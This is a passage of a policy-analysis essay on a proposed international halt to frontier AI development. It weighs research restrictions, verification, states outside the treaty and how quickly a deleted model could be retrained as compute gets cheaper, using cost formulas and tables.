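Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow improvement in methods. Their draft restricts research that would greatly raise the abilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed to develop it. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run over many small sites. States may not fund, teach or publish the banned research, or help anyone abroad to do it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains legal.

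The word "dramatically" could undermine the ban, because many small improvements can add up to a dramatic one. The 31-fold gain in the NanoGPT speedrun came from 77 records that averaged less than 5 percent each. The team recognises this problem in its own commentary, which calls for a ban on all research that might make AI more efficient to train. The related treaty text comes closer to that aim by restricting any improvement in the efficiency of developing or using leading models, as well as research into forms of AI beyond machine learning. Only wording this broad would do much to keep retraining expensive, but it would also affect the most researchers.

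Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if methods keep improving, the treaty must either fail or extend into people's homes. They cite precedents, including an American law that since 1946 has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

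Another of their precedents is less encouraging. The United States restricted cryptography as a military technology until 1996, but strong encryption is now in every smartphone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a precedent shows states can adopt a measure but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

### Research in secret

A government or a private group could carry on the research in secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures against this, including rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors in AI companies, automated review of the companies' code, and sting operations. A small team would still be hard to find. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett, which found that about half of the innovations used in two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had been developed with fewer than eight H100s. Eight is half the number that the draft treaty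 lets anyone own without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers need them to confirm what works at scale. Most researchers would also obey the law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and lost investment would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

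Even the upper end of that guess would change the sixteen-chip example a lot. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a tenth of the effort would turn a threefold yearly gain into one of about 12 percent. After two years, the sixteen chips would still need four years for the run instead of seven months. Progress would probably slow less than that, because researchers now duplicate much of each other's work, and a smaller group could focus on the most promising ideas.

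The estimate also assumes that people do the research. Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would achieve far less if AI systems could do the work. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. Models are easy to copy, and small ones can run on a home computer, so inspectors would find them harder to locate than people. But people have fewer legal and moral objections to intensive monitoring of software than of scientists.

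### States outside the treaty

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

In a post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that states outside the coalition could not get enough chips. American companies design most AI chips, one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the processors, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If the coalition included these countries and China, an outsider could neither buy nor make advanced chips, and its existing stock would gradually wear out. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, while outsiders would face trade restrictions. As a last resort, the draft treaty authorises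 sabotage or military strikes against a project that seems to be heading for superintelligence.

The team concedes that progress in algorithms outside the coalition could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in chips, but expects this to take many years for a country with little computing power. That may be too optimistic, because such a country could start from published open-weight models, and many of the innovations Barnett studied needed only a handful of chips. It could also hire researchers whom the treaty had put out of work. The team wants the coalition to pay for jobs in safer research for them, and the draft's commentary cites a similar scheme, begun in 1994, for former Soviet nuclear scientists.

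### A halt that wears out

Even a well-run halt would weaken over time. If progress slowed to a tenth of its old pace, ten years would bring what one year did before, and sixteen H100s would then need twenty months instead of five years. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that can last decades if necessary, though they admit this may prove impractical. They suggest ending it once researchers have spent years successfully solving AI safety problems and governments can control misuse.

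A temporary halt could still be worth having. North Korea, for example, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and did not test a nuclear weapon until 2006. But Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research, as well as limits on chips, to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### What a duty to delete would add

A duty to delete would close a gap in the draft's withdrawal clause. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and show that it will be unable to train or run dangerous systems afterwards. It must also hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues say this goes further than the withdrawal terms they readily found in earlier treaties. But the clause names only hardware, so the state could keep its model weights and smaller groups of chips. Since a leading model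 needs only a few chips to run, the state could keep using its best model on a small scale. It could also take the weights to a country with more chips.

The chip limits would in turn make deletion last longer. With only sixteen H100s and no better methods, a state would need thirty years to retrain the model in the earlier example, which takes 10,000 chips seventeen days. Deletion and the withdrawal clause cover each other's weaknesses. A state that gives up only its chips can still run the old model, and one that deletes only the model can quickly train another.

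Deletion would also remove AI systems that could carry on banned research. Scher's list suggests other ways to deal with them, such as monitoring what models produce or letting chips run only approved models. Inspectors would have to maintain these controls for as long as the models existed. Deletion would spare them that work, but only if they could confirm that no copy survived, and it would not affect models that developers had already published.

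Deleting existing models would mean giving up current AI, whose continued use is one of the draft's main attractions for governments. A treaty could limit the loss by deleting only the models best able to do AI research or cause serious harm directly. That would require testing what each model can do. The draft relies on compute instead, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Finished models are easier to assess, since inspectors can test them before deciding which to delete.

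Other authors have proposed to regulate weights instead of hardware. Li, Zhu and Lyu, in *Toward Algorithmic Disarmament*, would sort military and other high-risk models into legal categories by a score:

R = α log₁₀ C + β D + γ A

Here C is the scale of computing, D is the sensitivity of the data, and A is the model's autonomy. The weights α, β and γ set how much each counts. If C means training compute, the score has the same problem as a fixed threshold. A replacement trained with a hundredth of the original's compute would score 2α lower, even if it were equally capable and could do the same harm.

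### Deletion as a signal

Other governments might also learn something about a state's intentions from its decision to delete a model. The state gives up something that is expensive to replace at the time, and cheaper training later does not undo that loss. One might therefore hope that deletion remains good evidence of a state's intentions even after it has stopped being much of an obstacle to rebuilding the model.

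In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) explain why signals of this type are weak. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival, drawing on research into how states make credible promises. One option is to accept a sunk cost, a loss that a state takes immediately whatever it does later, but a state with bad intentions can accept the same loss.

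A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose other states' trust is worth H to an honest state and D to a deceptive one, and that deletion costs either of them K. Deletion distinguishes the two only if

D < K < H

because then the honest state is willing to pay and the deceptive one is not. Patell and Guest argue that in their case D is larger than H. Both states want to avoid an attack by frightened rivals, but the deceptive one also gains the chance to dominate them later. No value of K then satisfies the condition, so making the gesture more expensive does not help.

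Falling training costs make deletion an even weaker signal. An honest state gives up the model for good, while a deceptive one gives it up only until it trains a replacement, and loses almost nothing if it has hidden a copy. Deletion is also evidence only of the current government's aims. Patell and Guest stress that a state's aims can change with its leaders or with the power it acquires, so a deletion in 2026 would be weak evidence of what a government will want in 2036.

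This argument is strongest when states expect AI to bring overwhelming power. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if rivals doubt that such power is attainable, or that the United States would use it against them. States in a deletion treaty would also have less need to judge each other's motives, because each would delete its models in exchange for the others doing the same.

Deletion works better as what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action by which a state removes one of its own options. A state that deletes a model's weights loses the model's capabilities until it trains a replacement, whatever its intentions. The guarantee expires as retraining gets cheaper, but rivals may need reassurance only until they have caught up or found some other protection. They would have to confirm that the models they know about are gone and track chips to rule out secret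 models, so this use of deletion also depends on controls like those in MIRI's draft.

A penalty imposed on a state only if it breaks its promise would be more useful in the tenth year of an agreement. Patell and Guest suggest a state could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the state broke its commitments. Scher and colleagues mention a similar arrangement, as well as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. The state would lose computing power it uses for many other purposes, so the penalty would stay large even when a replacement model needed only a few chips. It might still be too small to deter a government that expected advanced AI to make it far richer, and a powerful state could try to take its chips back by force.

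## How long a deletion would hold: an estimate

The price of replacing a deleted model falls for two reasons. Training a model of that ability takes fewer operations each year, and each dollar buys more operations. Let C₀ be the cost of retraining on the day of the deletion, a the catch-up rate, and h the yearly gain in computation per dollar. The cost t years later is then

C(t) = C₀ / (a × h)ᵗ

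The retraining cost halves every ln 2 / ln(a × h) years and falls a hundredfold in ln 100 / ln(a × h) years. If a is 3 and h is 1.3, the cost falls 3.9-fold a year, so it halves about every six months and falls a hundredfold in 3.4 years.

### The first replacement

Suppose a state deletes a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is more than most of the Claude models of 2026 needed, as Kaplan disclosed. An H100 running at 40 percent of its rated 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need

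10²⁶ / (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7 × 10⁷ hours

At $2.50 an hour, these 70 million H100-hours cost $175 million.

Rents have varied considerably around that figure. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. In mid-October 2026, renters were paying $2.74 on one index of transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The same run would have cost about $120 million at the lowest price and almost $250 million at the highest. A year of progress in training methods would outweigh this twofold difference, even at the low end of the published estimates for recent models.

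### How much more a dollar buys each year

Byrnes uses 1.3 for h in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, based on an older estimate from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's newer estimate, based on sales of 24 types of AI chip, is higher. It puts growth in rated performance per dollar at about 49 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Growth also averaged about 49 percent a year over the nine years from Nvidia's P100 in 2016 to its GB300, which gives about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

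Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures count only the purchase price of the chip, so they leave out the rest of the server, the building and the electricity, which may not get cheaper at the same rate.

People who rent chips have seen less of this gain. In the price history accompanying SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a broad index of H100 rents fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then stayed level until spring 2026. One-year contracts, which suit a large training run better, cost about $3.05 an hour in early 2023 and were only about a quarter cheaper by March 2026, an improvement of 9 percent a year.

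Rents rose during 2026 because demand grew faster than supply. On one trading platform, the H100's rent rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in a month, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report from September. The newer B200 rented for $6.75 on the same platform. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.3 times the H100's speed for 16-bit numbers, so at those prices switching to the B200 gave a renter only about 10 percent more computation per dollar.

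B200 rents were 28 percent higher in November than in May, and rents for older chips had risen less, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. The shortage may have been easing by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus that sellers were struggling to find customers for.

An h of 1.3 falls between the 9 percent that contract renters saw and Epoch AI's 49 percent, and it seems a fair long-run guess. The choice of h makes little difference while research continues. If a is 3, the half-life is seven months with an h of 1.1 and five and a half months with an h of 1.5. If research stops completely, so that a is 1, the half-life is seven years with an h of 1.1 and 20 months with an h of 1.5.

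### Half-lives at different catch-up rates

The table uses 1.3 for h. Its catch-up rates come from the estimates for GPT-2 and for later models, including the sixfold rate from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The last column shows what the $175 million run would cost three years after the deletion.

| Catch-up rate a | Basis | Half-life | Time to a 100-fold fall | The $175 million run after three years |
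|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research frozen | 32 months | 17.6 years | $80 million |
| 1.6 | Training methods alone, since GPT-2 | 11 months | 6.3 years | $19 million |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 6 months | 3.4 years | $3 million |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4 months | 2.2 years | $370,000 |
| 10 | Best guess for recent models | 3.2 months | 1.8 years | $80,000 |
| 20 | Scher's personal estimate | 2.6 months | 1.4 years | $10,000 |

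The price of running a finished model is separate from these rates. *The Price of Progress* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that this price fell five- to tenfold a year for a given test score, but a state has to train a replacement before it can run one.

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, projected in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (March 2024) that the cost of training a model of any given ability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. That is about fourfold a year, almost the same as in the row for a catch-up rate of 3.

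Judging from GPT-2, the fast rates in the bottom rows cannot last, so a more realistic path starts fast and slows down. When the rate changes from year to year, the total fall in cost is the product of the yearly factors. If the catch-up rate is 10 in the first year and 1.6 in every later year, the cost falls 13-fold in the first year. The remaining 7.7-fold fall takes another 2.8 years, so the hundredfold fall takes 3.8 years. That is close to the 3.4 years for a steady rate of 3, even though the first-year rates are very different.

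If research continues, the cost of reversing a deletion will probably fall by 99 percent in two to four years. Four years seems more likely after a general deletion, because nobody could learn from the strongest models any more. GPT-2's retraining cost fell more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year, but even at that rate a 99 percent drop would take only about five years. To keep a deletion expensive to reverse for a decade or more, a treaty would have to hold the catch-up rate close to 1.

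### Money is the wrong measure for a great power

The United States or China could easily afford $175 million, which is roughly the price of two modern fighter aircraft. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $175 million every two days, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of recent findings. A government that badly wanted its deleted model back would pay the full price on the first day, so a lower price in the third year would not change its decision.

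Chips and time are better measures. A state with 100,000 H100s could repeat the run in about 29 days. Far more chips than that are in use. In the same quarter, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. Together, at 40 percent utilisation, those TPUs could repeat the run in about 35 hours.

A government could order companies to hand over these chips instead of buying them. It could also find enough of them without stopping the leading AI companies' work. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers' combined share, including the laboratories within Google and Meta, is still under half. Much of the rest runs other services in scattered data centres with slower links between them, so the government would need one or a few large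 sites for an efficient training run. But the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Some great powers could retrain a deleted model faster than others. Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so a training run that took Colossus 2 two days would take Horinger about four weeks. The difference is only a matter of weeks, though that could be important in a crisis.

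### Training time and treaty notice

Arms control treaties usually require a state to give notice before it withdraws. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty both required six, and MIRI's draft superintelligence agreement would require twelve. All of these periods are longer than the 29 days that 100,000 H100s would need to finish the run. A state could finish it within twelve months with 8,000 H100s, within six with 16,000, and within three with 32,000.

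A state that respects the treaty can't start the training run until its notice period ends. It could use that time to check its old code, assemble its data and practise on small models, unless the treaty forbids those too. Deletion would then add only about a month to a notice period of three to twelve months. For a great power, most of the delay comes from the notice period, which doesn't shrink as training gets cheaper.

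But states don't always wait. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it took effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that it had to wait only the one remaining day. A state that gives such short notice, or trains in secret before giving any, leaves its rivals only the time that retraining takes. Deletion still helps in that case, but rivals would need to notice the training run and respond within about a month, and a state with more chips could cut that to days.

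If the state also had to surrender its large chip clusters, as MIRI's draft requires, it would need to rebuild its stock of chips before retraining. Rebuilding would take much longer than the training run.

### Smaller states, firms and hidden projects

The falling price matters much more to a state or company that could not afford the first replacement. An actor with budget B can pay for the run after ln(C₀/B) / ln(a × h) years. The next table applies this formula to the $175 million run, again with h = 1.3.

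| Budget for the run | Research frozen | Catch-up rate of 3 | Catch-up rate of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 8 years | 19 months | 10 months |
| $1 million | 20 years | 3.8 years | 2 years |
| $100,000 | 28 years | 5.5 years | 2.9 years |

A well-funded start-up could spend $20 million, and a university group or a criminal organisation could perhaps find $1 million. Unless research slows, the number of possible violators grows from a few governments and companies to thousands of organisations within about four years. This increase matters more for a treaty than the falling cost for its most powerful members, because inspectors can watch a few large companies far more easily than thousands of small organisations.

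Having the money does not guarantee access to chips. When SemiAnalysis tried to find just 64 H100s or similar chips early in 2026, half the providers it asked had none left. Most large providers also prefer to rent for at least a year, so a small company can't easily rent 100,000 H100s for only 29 days. At March prices, a one-year contract for that many would cost $2.1 billion, twelve times the nominal cost of the run. The company could instead rent 8,000 for the whole year at about $165 million, which would save almost $2 billion but take eleven months longer. A government that can requisition chips would not have to choose between the larger contract and the longer wait.

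Export controls would also delay some states. Scharre estimated that by 2027 a state limited to older chips would pay about ten times as much for training as one with the latest chips. With a catch-up rate of 3 and no further improvement in its chips, such a state would need 2.1 years of improvements in methods to offset the tenfold difference in cost. This agrees with Scharre's conclusion that restricted states would be two to three years behind.

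The agreement depends on one of his conditions, that better methods remain widely available. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest that this is less certain now than in 2024, so a smaller state may have to wait until the new techniques are published, leaked or used in open-weight models.

A project hiding from inspectors is limited less by money than by the risk of being found. At Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 per H100, a thousand of them cost $26 million before servers and electricity, which many governments could afford. The original run would take eight years on those chips, long enough for a whistleblower to come forward or a government to fall. A run started three years later on the same chips would take three and a half months at a catch-up rate of 3, or three days at a rate of 10. Cheaper chips don't help a hidden project that can't safely buy more, so only better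 methods shorten its wait. Limits on research would therefore do more against it than further limits on chip sales.

### Experiments, failures and the full cost of development

The formula gives the cost of one successful final training run. At the time of GPT-4, Scharre estimated that such a run cost tens of millions of dollars and that the full cost, including earlier runs and experiments, was around $100 million. If the final run cost $20 million to $50 million, the full cost was two to five times as much.

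The gap may be wider now. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so each cost less than $175 million to train at $2.50 per chip-hour. That is under 2 percent of what the company spent on computing in a single quarter. Much of the rest went to serving customers, but a large part must have gone to research and to training runs that did not lead to a product.

If a developer has to spend m times the price of the final run, every date in the tables moves later by ln m / ln(a × h) years, but the half-life does not change. A fivefold cost adds 14 months at a catch-up rate of 3 and less than eight months at a rate of 10. The developer of the deleted model would avoid most of this extra cost, but a newcomer would have to repeat some of the experiments. This is another reason the deletion would hold longer against smaller actors than against the state that carried it out.

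### Data, staff and post-training

Data and staff do not get cheaper nearly as fast as training compute. Byrnes points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data written by human experts. A state without such datasets would have to buy them, have other models write them, or do without.

Suppose 100 engineers work for six months at a cost of $1 million a year each. Their $50 million is less than a quarter of the total bill on the first day. At a catch-up rate of 3, the run itself costs only $45 million after one year, so the staff already cost more. If F stands for these fixed costs, the formula becomes

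C(t) = F + C₀ / (a × h)ᵗ

With F at $50 million, the total falls about fourfold in three years, from $225 million to $53 million, while the run alone gets 59 times cheaper. Fixed costs of this size would keep out a university group for a long time, but not a government. AI agents that can do some of the engineering would lower these costs.

The later stages of training make the first replacement more expensive than in the simple calculation. During reinforcement learning the model generates a great deal of text, and chips usually generate text less efficiently than they process it. If half of the 10²⁶ operations ran at 10 percent utilisation instead of 40, the job would take 175 million H100-hours, or 73 days on a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and cost about $440 million.

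These stages also make total compute a weaker guide to ability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later training of a smaller model. The low rate of 1.6 in the table comes from contests in first-stage training, so it may be a poor guide to replacing a model whose dangerous skill came from reinforcement learning.

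### A minimum rebuilding time

A team needs time to prepare for the run, test the result and correct mistakes, however short the run becomes. If this work takes three months, a state with 100,000 H100s needs about four months in total at the start. A year later, with a catch-up rate of 3, the run takes ten days and the total is still more than three months. After five years, the run takes about three hours and the total is about three months.

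Deletion would therefore delay a great power by perhaps a few months at the start, and that delay wouldn't shrink much later. Three months is only a guess. A company that had kept its staff and chips working on permitted models might be ready within weeks, and a government that expected to withdraw could prepare in advance.

### Sudden advances

Both tables assume steady progress, but recent progress has not been steady. Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising faster in 2024. Six months later, growth in the length of software tasks that models can complete, as tracked by METR, sped up by 40 percent.

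A single discovery could shorten the time a deletion holds by more than an ordinary acceleration would, especially where progress is otherwise slowest. Suppose someone finds a method that cuts the compute needed 7.2-fold, as Ho estimates the Transformer did. At a catch-up rate of 3, the hundredfold fall would come about a year and a half sooner. If a treaty has frozen research and only chips are getting cheaper, the fall would come seven and a half years sooner than the 17.6 years it would otherwise take. A state that made the discovery would have a strong reason to keep it secret, and the other parties would go on believing that retraining was as expensive as before.
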